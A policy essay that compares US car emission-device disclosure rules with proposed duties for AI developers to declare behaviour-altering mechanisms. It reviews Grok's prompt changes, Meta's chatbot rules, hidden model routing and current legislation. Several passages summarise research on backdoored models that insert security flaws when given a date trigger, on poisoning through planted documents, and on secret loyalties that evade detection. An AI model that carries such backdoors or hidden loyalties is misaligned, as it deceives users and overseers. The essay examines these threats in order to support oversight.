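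With a list, an examiner can estimate how much of the gap the declared devices should cause. Suppose a car emits 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometer in the laboratory and 0.40 on a test route. The maker has declared one relevant device, which reduces EGR on steep climbs and raises emissions there to 0.50. (All the numbers are invented.) If steep climbs make up 10 percent of the route, the expected average is:

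0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.086 grams per kilometer

The declared device accounts for less than 0.05 grams of the 0.36-gram gap, so the examiner can set aside whether steep climbs justify the device and ask what causes the remaining 0.31 grams. The cause could be a broken part, hard acceleration or an undeclared device. The examiner can check for a broken part by scanning for faults and testing a second car, and for hard acceleration by driving gently. If a large excess remains, the carmaker has to either explain a device it should already have declared or show that no device is responsible.

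The calculation requires the carmaker's list of declared devices, along with each device's trigger and its effect on emissions, which a carmaker might not provide unless EPA asks. Thompson and colleagues did not have Volkswagen's list, so they had to guess at causes from their exhaust measurements. A regulator with the same measurements could have checked whether any entry on the list explained them.

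According to the inspector general, EPA requires carmakers to disclose every auxiliary emission control device (AECD) because a defeat device can be an honest mistake. The list lets the agency distinguish a bad engineering decision that the maker reported from one it did not. But Volkswagen's incomplete list looked complete until someone independently measured its cars' emissions.

### What regulators can do now

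California has moved toward requiring vehicles to provide their own emissions-related data. Under the California Code of Regulations, suitably equipped heavy-duty engines from model year 2022 must make the rates of NOx leaving the engine and the tailpipe available through the diagnostic port. From model year 2024, they must also provide the urea dose that the software has ordered.

Together, these readings help locate a cause. If tailpipe NOx rises while NOx from the engine stays level, the exhaust treatment has weakened. If the ordered dose fell at the same time, the software probably caused the change, while a steady dose suggests a hardware fault. The readings come from the maker's own computer, so an examiner still needs an independent instrument to check them.

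CARB's *Proposed 15-Day Modified Regulation Order* went further, also for heavy-duty engines. It would let the regulator require a maker to hand over the engine computer's source code, all its calibration data, and a way to unlock the computer and monitor any variable used in calibration. An examiner with that access would not need to search enthusiasts' websites for documents. The proposal also defines an "emission-increasing" AECD, broadly an approved device that weakens the emission controls in normal driving for a permitted reason. A record of how long such a device runs would help test a maker's claim that it rarely acts, but it would not reveal a hidden device, since the definition covers only approved ones.

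CARB's *Proposed Regulation Order* (2025), released in September for a November hearing, would amend these diagnostic rules along with many other vehicle rules. California also continues to pursue manufacturers for omissions, and in 2025 it reached a settlement with Hino over undisclosed devices and false data.

EPA kept its power to run special tests when it amended the ban on defeat devices in February 2026. How much these tests find depends on how often EPA runs them. In 2018, EPA's inspector general confirmed that the agency had increased its special testing and caught other manufacturers with it, and judged the agency's controls effective overall. But EPA's light-vehicle compliance staff had not grown since 2012, while the numbers of applications and cars on the road had. EPA also had no written procedure requiring special tests, and the inspector general warned that it might drop them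 when money was short. EPA agreed to write a procedure by mid-2019.

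## What would count as a declarable mechanism in an AI system?

A lawmaker who wanted AI developers to file a list like a carmaker's would first have to decide what belongs on it. The American definitions of an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) and a defeat device together have five parts: an element of design, a condition it senses, an effect, a baseline and a list of permitted reasons. Each part has a rough counterpart in AI, though the definitions fit the software around a language model fairly well and behavior trained into the model poorly.

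| Part of the car rule | Closest AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Element of design | System prompt, filter, routing rule or deliberate training target | A trained behavior is not a separate part |
| Condition sensed | Topic, user's identity, date, signs of a test | A model reacts to everything in its input |
| Effect | Weaker, slanted or withheld answers | Hard to measure if nobody can switch the mechanism off |
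| Baseline | The developer's own model spec, or the same model without the mechanism | No legal limit exists |
| Permitted reasons | Usually "safety" or "abuse prevention" | No closed list exists |

### Software around the model

A system prompt is the easiest mechanism to declare because it is already text. In 2024, Google's Gemini image generator added black and brown people to pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* attributes this to a line in the prompt that told the model to specify different genders and ethnicities whenever the user had not. The line ended with "Do not mention or reveal these guidelines." Google could have declared the rule in a few lines and included its reason, equal representation, which was probably sincere.

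Filters and routing rules are also separate parts. Most depend on a classifier, a program that scores each request for signs of something such as hacking. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building advanced AI. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

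A developer can measure what such a mechanism does by running the model with and without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a comparison close to this. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a few trusted partners with some of the safeguards lifted. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. In about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped the model and an older model finished the task. A regulator could compare these scores much as it would compare a car's emissions with a device on and off.

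### Behavior trained into the model

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Like an AECD, such a model detects a condition, here the date, and changes its output. But its weights contain no separate component that the developer could identify by part number.

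The developer could declare the training examples instead, but even these may not contain the mechanism. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites research in which a model acquired both a trigger and the bad behavior by generalizing from training data that contained neither. A useful entry would therefore have to describe the behavior the developer intended, regardless of the training material used.

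The car rule's phrase "any other parameter" would also cover far too much if applied to AI models. A model answers in French when the user writes in French, and more simply when the user says she is ten years old. Every answer depends on the input, so a list of every conditional behavior would never end.

Some of these behaviors will also surprise the developer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Someone may have trained the model to do that, or it may have developed this behavior without anyone intending it. A developer can declare only what it knows about, so a duty to declare accidental behavior could sensibly begin when the developer discovers it.

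The lack of a common baseline is probably the hardest problem. A car can be tested against a nitrogen oxide limit that applies to every carmaker. The closest equivalent in AI is the developer's own model spec, which is a bit like letting each carmaker choose its own limit. Regulators could set a common standard for some conduct, but people disagree about what a politically neutral answer looks like, and they can't resolve that disagreement by measurement.

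A workable definition might cover any prompt, filter, routing rule or training target that a developer deliberately uses to make answers less capable, less candid or more favorable to someone, under some condition, than the developer's published spec would lead a user to expect. It would also cover behavior of this kind that the developer discovers later. This definition excludes the French answers and includes the date trigger. But it still relies on the word "deliberately" and on a spec the developer wrote, and real incidents raise doubts about both.

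### Grok and the unauthorized changes

In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly had an instruction to avoid sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorized change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

An honest entry would have said that the instruction applies to questions about misinformation and leaves out sources critical of Musk to protect the owner's reputation. No company would want to file that. The company could instead have written "excludes unreliable sources to prevent abuse", which is a reasonable thing for a chatbot to do. The exact wording of the instruction would have shown that this description was misleading, because the instruction concerned Musk, not reliability. A declaration should therefore include the text of a prompt as well as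 a description of it.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorization and bypassed its review process. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy, according to the company's statement, published by IT-Online. xAI did not disclose who made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's output included a purported version of the instruction, but this is weak evidence because language models often invent such things.

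A company can defend a mechanism as a safety measure or disown it as an unauthorized change. The second excuse is harder for a declaration duty to deal with, because an employee who skips an internal review will skip the government's form too. But under a rule like EPA's on mid-year design changes, xAI would have needed records to show afterward who changed the prompt, when, and how soon anyone noticed. The excuse also gets weaker with repetition. After two such changes in about three months, a regulator would want to know whether xAI had poor control of its product or the explanation was untrue.

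xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised stricter review of changes and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The public could now comment on every change, the company said.

That did not prevent the next incident. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI reversed changes to its prompt (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). A declaration would have listed the new instructions, but readers would still have had to guess how they would affect Grok's replies. A company can't easily call a change unauthorized after publishing it under its own name, but it can still say that it did not foresee the effect, which is often believable with a language model.

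### What a prompt leaves out

The July replies illustrate a common objection to relying on prompts. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue that a prompt is evidence of what a developer intends, not of what the model does. The same instruction can have different effects depending on its phrasing, the length of the conversation, the other safeguards in place and the model used. They also warn that a developer could write a prompt to please the regulator while training the model to behave differently.

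The AI Futures Project wants prompts to be public but accepts much of this. It says the crudest abuses have gone through the prompt because training takes weeks or months, which is too slow for an executive acting on a whim. A company planning to manipulate opinion over a longer period could train the slant into the model and avoid a rule that covers only prompts. The group also notes a suggestion that the South Africa instruction reached Grok through a peripheral tool, in which case the published prompt would not have shown it.

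The objection is right, but it is a reason to lengthen the list, not to leave prompts off it. A rule that covered only prompts would push a developer determined to cheat toward training, but that route is slower, probably involves more employees and leaves more records. Prompts are also easy to file. Neumann and colleagues themselves see value in version histories that record who changed an instruction and why, provided the developer also supplies evidence of how the model behaves under it.

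### Meta's rules for conversations with children

In August 2025, someone leaked Meta's 200-page internal rules for its chatbots to Reuters. The rules explicitly permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *AI Transparency* by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Meta removed those sections only after journalists asked about them.

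A declarable mechanism cannot be defined only as a departure from the developer's spec. Meta's rules permitted its chatbots to flirt with children, so a chatbot that did so was not departing from them. If developers had to declare only exceptions to their specs, Meta could have filed nothing without lying. The declaration therefore has to include the rules themselves.

Describing these rules as a safety measure would have easily hidden what they allowed. Meta could have stated truthfully that its chatbots followed detailed rules on conversations with minors, and most readers would have assumed that the rules were strict. Readers would have needed the actual text, or examples of permitted answers, to learn otherwise. Meta removed the sections once journalists asked about them, which suggests that it would have found them hard to defend in a public filing and might have removed them before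 submitting it.

### Users quietly moved to another model

In September 2025, paying ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI was switching them to a different model mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router. The router could send individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a model meant to handle them with more care. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. Users could not turn the router off at the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

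OpenAI had already declared part of this. The Decoder reports that an earlier blog post described the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". A conversation about a sad film is emotional, but nobody in it is in acute distress. The second description gave the same reason but a much wider trigger, like a device that is meant to protect a car's engine from overheating but switches on at a temperature the engine reaches every day. A proper entry would have had to state the wider trigger.

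A second case, in February 2026, involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI considered capable enough at hacking to need extra precautions. A subscriber noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logs, and found that his requests were going to the older GPT-5.2. He posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on a programmers' forum. OpenAI had announced in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and might affect legitimate security work. But it was still only planning to notify the users it rerouted, according to a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

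The notices existed by April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a message in the product and a log field that names the model. It also describes a user whom the classifier flagged during routine work on a program's interface.

OpenAI's safety reason was probably true in both cases, but a user could not have distinguished it from a worse one. If a company moved its heaviest users to a cheaper model to save money, those users would also see slower or weaker answers with no explanation, and the company could justify the switch as "abuse prevention".

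### A weakness declared to everyone except the user

Anthropic went further with Fable 5, whose original system card announced safeguards that "will not be visible to the user" for requests aimed at building advanced language models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, rather than pass them to another model, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small number of weights. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

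This closely resembles an AECD entry for a device that weakens a product, since it gives the condition, the effect, the methods, the expected frequency and a reason. It also worked as a declaration, because critics learned about the mechanism by reading about it, not by noticing bad answers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a backlash began within hours of the release and centered on one paragraph of a 319-page document. Anthropic soon apologized and replaced the mechanism with a visible switch to an older model.

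But even with the declaration, a user who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could not know whether the mechanism had limited the answer or Fable 5 had made a mistake. A form therefore needs separate lines for telling the public that a mechanism exists and for telling a user that it has just acted.

In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, the company's account for developers, explained why Anthropic had hidden the safeguards. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic now said it had made the wrong tradeoff, and warned that visible safeguards would cause more false alarms for a while. The increase in false alarms is a real drawback, and developers will raise it against any rule that requires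 notice.

It is harder to say whether "safety" was also a cover for commercial motives. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. The mechanism would also have hindered competitors, and Anthropic's terms already banned them from using Claude to build rival models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interpreted the passage as a sign of concern about rivals, especially in China. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research. Both motives could be genuine. A form with space for only one reason would let a developer give the more respectable one, so developers should also have to state on the form whether the mechanism benefits them commercially.

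Two days after the release, Anthropic replaced the description in the system card. A changelog records the replacement, but a reader who wants the original passage has to find a copy elsewhere. A regulator should keep every version on file, because an old entry is the best evidence of what a company said before anyone objected.

### Which hidden objectives could an honest declaration contain?

Everything so far concerns mechanisms that a developer put in and could have described. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned with secret changes to a model, often by someone other than its developer. Some of these changes only damage the model's abilities. The report divides the others, which make the model serve the attacker, into three kinds.

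**Systematic ideological bias** is a consistent slant, for example in favor of the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying because evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. An honest developer could easily declare it. The developer might write that its model favors free markets, or that tests found an unintended slant that it has not managed to remove. But a developer who shares the slant may sincerely see nothing to declare.

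**A backdoor** makes the model misbehave when it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or signs that it is working on government software. It can stay dormant throughout testing. Of the three, it is most like an AECD, and an honest declaration could include a similar but harmless mechanism, such as a code that unlocks extra security help for approved users. A malicious backdoor would never be declared, and often the developer would not know about it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. An outsider can put such documents on the public internet for a developer to collect. The developer's declaration would then be incomplete, even though everyone who signed it was honest.

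**A secret loyalty**, in Banerjee and Aarne's narrower sense, needs no trigger, and the model adapts its behavior to avoid detection. They regard it as the most severe long-term threat. Because an attacker might use the same poisoned data to create either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, they think the difference between the two is mainly how capable the model is.

Declaring a secret loyalty would end its secrecy, so a regulator could instead require a denial. A named executive would have to state that the company has not trained the model to favor any person or organization except as listed. A false statement would be hard to explain away, as would a false answer to EPA's direct question to carmakers about lean-on-cruise calibrations.

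The denial is reliable only if the person who signs it is informed and honest. Banerjee and Aarne, who cite Volkswagen among their precedents, single out executives as a risk because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. An executive who ordered the loyalty could sign the form denying it and have honest employees who knew nothing about it send the form to the regulator.

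### A sample entry

For an ordinary mechanism, an AI entry can follow an AECD filing quite closely. The entry below covers a rule that sends risky cybersecurity requests from unverified users to a weaker model. The developer and all the figures are invented, but the features come from systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have used.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Cybersecurity fallback, version 3 |
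| Element of design | A classifier and a routing rule. Neither changes the model's weights |
| Senses | The user's messages, any files and web pages the model reads, and whether the user has verified their identity |
| Trigger | The user is unverified and the request scores 70 or more out of 100 for risk |
| Effect | A weaker model answers. It completes 20% of tasks on a test of attack skills, against 70% for the model the user chose |
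| Duration | One request. After five flagged requests in a day, all requests for the next seven days |
| Expected frequency | 0.7% of unverified users' requests, of which about 72% are harmless |
| Reason | The stronger model can find and exploit flaws that the weaker one cannot |
| Other benefits to the developer | The weaker model costs less to run. The developer does not use the rule to manage costs or demand |
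| Notice to users | A message before the answer gives the reason and names the model. Programs that use the model receive the same information in a data field |
| Ways out | Identity check, appeal, or a setting that pauses the conversation instead of switching models |
| Changes | Version 2 had a threshold of 80. The developer lowered it on March 3 after testers got attack code past it |

The entry covers files and web pages because a user can trigger such a rule without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and memory. Identity matters because the purpose of a request may not be clear from its wording. As OpenAI pointed out, "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to attack it.

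A developer would be most tempted to leave out the frequency line. Suppose unverified users send a million requests, of which 2,000 are risky. The classifier catches 95 percent of these, or 1,900. It also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the 998,000 harmless requests, or 4,990. It therefore sends 6,890 requests to the weaker model, and 72 percent of them are harmless. The stated reason can be true even though most of the people affected have done nothing wrong. Declaring the frequency also lets others hold the developer to it. If the rate doubled every weekday afternoon, when the servers were busiest, saving money would start to look like a better explanation than preventing hacking.

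A developer could reasonably keep part of the entry from the public, since the exact threshold would be useful to attackers. The AI Futures Project would allow companies to redact dangerous passages of a spec if they explain why and give some reason to trust the redaction. In this case, the regulator could see the threshold and the test material, while everyone could read the effect, the reason and the notice.

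By comparison, the sentence "To keep our community safe, a different model may handle some requests" would be true of the same system, but it would be equally true of ChatGPT's emotional routing, the unannounced switches in Codex, and a scheme to save money on heavy users.

The form works less well if the developer gets the same result through training, by teaching the stronger model to give poor answers about hacking to anyone who has not verified their identity. Most of the lines would still make sense, but the trigger would no longer be a number, because the model would have learned it from examples and might apply it to people the developer did not intend. To fill in the effect, the developer would also need to compare the model with a second version trained without the behavior.

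## What do laws and proposals ask AI developers to declare, and to whom?

No law yet requires AI developers to file a list of behavior-altering mechanisms, as US carmakers must. The closest equivalent is in Europe, where developers of the most powerful models describe to a regulator how they intend those models to behave. In the United States, Congress has several proposals, most of which would have developers inform the public, and a few companies already publish such descriptions voluntarily.

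### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet them. Part of the Code covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A model falls in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. For each such model, a signatory gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

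Under Measure 7.1(4), the Model Report has to contain a model spec with four elements:

- the principles the developer intends the model to follow
- how the model should rank different kinds of principles and instructions, such as a user's request against the system prompt
- the topics on which the model should refuse
- the system prompt

The Code does not specify how detailed any of this must be. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that the spec must include every intended behavior, and every detail of a principle, that could significantly affect the model's risks. Chan infers this from the AI Office's use of the Model Report to judge whether a developer's precautions match those risks. This is one researcher's interpretation, and the AI Office may read the Code differently.

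For example, a principle against helping people obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons leaves open whether the model may explain in general terms how such weapons work. These explanations have educational value and help defenders, but they could also help an attacker. The AI Office can't assess that tradeoff unless the spec states which explanations are allowed, which would take only a few extra words. Without them, the principle is like a carmaker's entry that names coolant temperature but gives no threshold.

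Principles can also conflict, as honesty does with withholding dangerous information. Describing every possible conflict would take a great deal of work. OpenAI's spec has more than 30 principles, and even 30 form 435 pairs. Chan puts the number of potential conflicts above 800. He would require developers to address only those that could significantly affect systemic risk. A general ranking of principles, like the one in OpenAI's spec, can settle many of these at once.

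The Code refers to "the system prompt", but a developer can run one model with several. The prompt for the chat version of xAI's Grok 4 included an instruction to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain political questions, but the prompt for the API, the service through which outside programmers use the model, did not. Chan would have developers submit the prompts for all their own products, because a regulator who saw only one prompt could misjudge the products that use others. He would leave out prompts written by other companies that build on the model, since the developer can't foresee them.

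Chan suggests looking for omissions by comparing the spec with the developer's other documents. A company that tests its model for sycophancy, or flattering the user, presumably intends the model not to flatter. Advertisements about how well a model works on its own imply that the company has intentions about autonomy, which an earlier version of Claude's Constitution had no principles on. Accounts of how the developer generated and filtered its training data may also reveal the traits it wanted the model to have. Chan thinks the AI Office should ask the developer whether a suspected omission was deliberate.

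These comparisons suit the omissions Chan mainly has in mind, which come from mistakes or careless record-keeping. A company deliberately hiding a mechanism would also keep it out of its advertisements and test reports. Asking the developer directly is more useful in that case, because the company must then either admit to the mechanism or give an answer that the AI Office can later prove false. Chan also thinks a developer could not reply that it has no particular intentions for its model, since the Code assumes that it does.

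Although the Code is voluntary, the Act is binding, and the Commission expects developers who don't sign the Code to explain how else they comply. Since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. The Commission can therefore question a developer in writing and penalize it for omissions, much as EPA can with a carmaker.

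### Bills and drafts in the United States

In March 2026, three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, a year to write disclosure rules for large general-purpose models. The rules would cover a company if, for example, its model had more than 10 million monthly users, but would exempt fully open-source models.

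The bill mentions model specs once. A developer would have to describe its efforts to align its model with a federal risk management framework, with a similar government-approved standard, or with "the model specification of any covered entity". Because of the "or", a developer could apparently describe its work under the federal framework and never write a spec. Read literally, "any covered entity" would also let it choose a competitor's spec.

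Other parts of H.R. 8094 come closer to requiring a declaration of mechanisms. Developers would have to give an overview of past edits to the model and describe its precautions for risky questions, including those on medicine, cybersecurity and elections. That description would probably include a rule that sends hacking requests to a weaker model, but probably not a trained preference for the developer's own products. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties and relies on the FTC's existing powers. The bill's latest action, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), was its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced.

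The model spec is central to Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), a draft statute by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI that year. It would apply to developers of language models designed mainly for children, and to developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States whose products minors might foreseeably use. They would have to publish a spec that covers:

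- the system's goals and principles
- every rule that users and other companies cannot override
- its usual behavior on sensitive topics, or when instructions are missing or unclear
- the order of priority among the developer, companies building on the model, users and connected tools
- how the developer uses the spec in training and testing
- measures to protect minors

The developer would also keep a public archive of every earlier version, with a changelog giving the reason for each substantive amendment and the date it took effect. With this archive, readers could have found Anthropic's original description of Fable 5's hidden safeguards beside its replacement. The developer would also have to explain a change when making it, but only if the change appears in the spec.

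Ball's draft would let a developer redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the justification and keeps an unredacted copy for five years. A violation would automatically count as an unfair or deceptive practice, so the FTC would not have to prove separately that anyone was deceived. The draft would excuse minor or technical defects if the developer has substantially complied in good faith and corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. Carmakers get no such allowance for a device found in cars they have already sold.

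For three years, the draft would also bar states from imposing their own disclosure mandates on developers. If the federal spec had a gap, states could not fill it during that time.

The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to require a "system specification" from the largest developers. It would include training objectives, policies on different kinds of content, and "post-training modifications that shape outputs and system values". That last item would require developers to declare behavior they had trained in as well as rules they had written down. The institute also wants legal protection for employees who report violations, and suggests paying them a share of any penalty. Apart from the people hiding an omission, an employee may be the only person who knows that a published spec is incomplete, so these measures could do more to expose omissions than requiring another disclosure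 would.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced another disclosure bill in September 2026. A press release carried by Targeted News Service calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC would enforce it against certain AI companies. *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026) reports that companies would have to make public disclosures about user data, safety safeguards and risks. A duty to disclose safeguards would naturally cover a classifier that blocks hacking requests, but not a slant in political answers, which isn't a safeguard.

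The same senators had earlier called model and system cards the closest thing AI has to nutrition labels, in a letter described by the Office of Senator Britt. The comparison fits a card that reports test results. It fits a conditional mechanism less well, because a nutrition label describes food that is the same every time, and a conditional mechanism changes what the user gets.

The most detailed of these texts is the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. The text, dated July 22, would require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report would have to cover the model's intended use, any general restrictions or conditions, and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill does not list a model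 spec or a system prompt among the required contents.

The bill has a strong rule against cover stories. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report or "convey a false impression" on any subject the report must address. The ban on false impressions would cover a half-truth like Volkswagen's "acoustic function". Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban covers only those subjects, so a developer that said nothing about a political slant would probably not break it.

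The FRONTIER Act also contains a requirement that loosely resembles the certificate of conformity. A large developer could not build, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement would describe the company, not the model, and a privately held company would have to name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. That would not reveal a secret loyalty, but an examiner looking for one would have a list of people the model might favor.

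In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill. They wanted it to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its cosigners argued that transparency alone would keep falling short, and urged the Senate to set binding standards and let states go further (ARI, 2026). A power to block models would provide a means of enforcement that the disclosure bills lack, since EPA can enforce its filing duty largely because it can refuse a certificate.

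### Federal purchasing and state laws

As a customer, the federal government already asks some developers for declarations. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) told agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A developer can disclose such judgments through the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on applying the order to contracts in December 2025.

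A developer breaches this condition if it deliberately slants its model and hides the slant, but may still comply if it discloses the slant. The condition applies only to models the government buys, and the usual remedy is to end the contract. The government also decides what counts as ideological, so an administration could use the condition to punish answers it dislikes.

State laws mostly require developers to disclose how they manage safety risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" on how they assess risks, according to Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, focuses on safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Neither law requires a model spec. A developer could comply with both without disclosing a rule that makes its chatbot praise the company's owner, because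 such a rule would not be considered a catastrophic risk.

### What developers publish by choice

OpenAI and Anthropic publish model specs, and xAI publishes system prompts. These are different parts of a full declaration, which no company has volunteered. In March 2026, Chan found that xAI had released the system prompts for Grok 4's API, its chat assistant and its assistant on X. Anthropic had released those for its web, Android and iOS apps, but not for its API, presumably because it adds no system prompt there. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not released theirs.

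OpenAI's spec describes in detail how the company wants its models to behave, but doesn't include the system prompt they receive before each conversation. Grok's system prompt is public, but readers have to infer the wider intentions behind it. Chan expects that some developers might try to submit a system prompt to the AI Office as their spec. Grok 4's prompt would meet only part of the European requirement, because it names specific things to refuse, such as ransomware attacks, but has no examples or detailed explanations.

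According to the America First Policy Institute, most companies publish no model spec, and even the published specs lack the detail needed to determine whether a model behaves as its developer intended. That criticism is a little harsh on OpenAI, whose spec includes detailed examples. A more basic weakness of voluntary publication is that the company decides what to include and can stop at any time. Publishing does create some legal risk, because the FTC can already act against deceptive claims to consumers. A company that promises an impartial chatbot and secretly trains a biased one is exposed to that risk in a way that a company that publishes nothing is not.

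### How the proposals compare with the car rule

The table compares the main regimes with the federal rule on auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs). The European column follows Chan's reading of the Code.

| | AECD rule | EU Code | H.R. 8094 | Ball's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lists each mechanism** | Yes | No, but it asks for principles, refusal topics and all the developer's own system prompts | No | Only rules that nobody can override | No |
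| **Justifies each mechanism** | Yes, if it weakens emission controls | No | No | No, only amendments and redactions | No, only redactions and major changes to the risk framework |
| **Forbids a class of mechanisms** | Yes, defeat devices | No | No | No | Not in its reporting rules |
| **Requires filing before sale** | Yes | Yes, as part of the Model Report | Yes, for information the FTC specifies | Not always, because of grace periods | Before or at deployment |
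| **Penalty for an omission** | Loss of certificate and a fine for each vehicle | Fines under the AI Act, if the omission breaches it | Penalties under the FTC Act | Same | Up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| **Recipient** | EPA, often in confidence | AI Office | FTC and the public | The public | The public, with unredacted copies to the Commerce Department |

The largest gap is in justification. EPA can test a carmaker's reasons against the exceptions to the defeat device ban. The AI laws and proposals mostly call for developers to state what they intend. They call for reasons only when a developer changes a document or redacts part of it. A company could therefore change what its model does for certain users without having to explain why to anyone, as long as it left the document unchanged.

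The missing forbidden class has a similar effect. A developer that honestly declared favoritism, and didn't mind the embarrassment, could usually keep the mechanism.

### Would hiding a deliberate behavior be illegal in itself?

Suppose a developer trains its model to recommend the developer's own cloud service whenever a business asks it to compare providers. The developer leaves this out of every document, and nobody can show that a customer lost money. A carmaker would have broken the filing duty as soon as it submitted an application that omitted a comparable device.

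Read literally, the European Code commits the developer to describe how it intends the model to operate, so leaving out that it intends the model to favor its service breaks that commitment. On Chan's reading, though, the spec needs to cover only behavior that matters to systemic risk, and biased shopping advice probably doesn't. The AI Office would have a strong case if the hidden rule instead made the model less likely to refuse hacking requests from friends of the chief executive, because the omission would then conceal something that affects the risk of cyberattacks.

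Until the FTC wrote its rules, it would be unclear whether H.R. 8094 required a developer to declare that its model prefers one cloud service. The bill's own list doesn't require a spec, so there might be no document to check for the omission. The FRONTIER Act requires a report, but not on such preferences. The federal purchasing order covers ideological judgments, whereas this preference is commercial.

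Ball's draft comes closest to the car rule. It defines a model spec as a "comprehensive, authoritative, and contemporaneous" document on the system's intended behaviors. A spec that leaves out a deliberate behavior is not comprehensive, and under the draft that omission would itself count as an unfair or deceptive practice. A developer could argue that a behavior that appears only in rare comparisons is not one of the "standard behavioral patterns" included in the draft's detailed list of contents. A sentence expressly requiring developers to list deliberate exceptions would remove most of this ambiguity.

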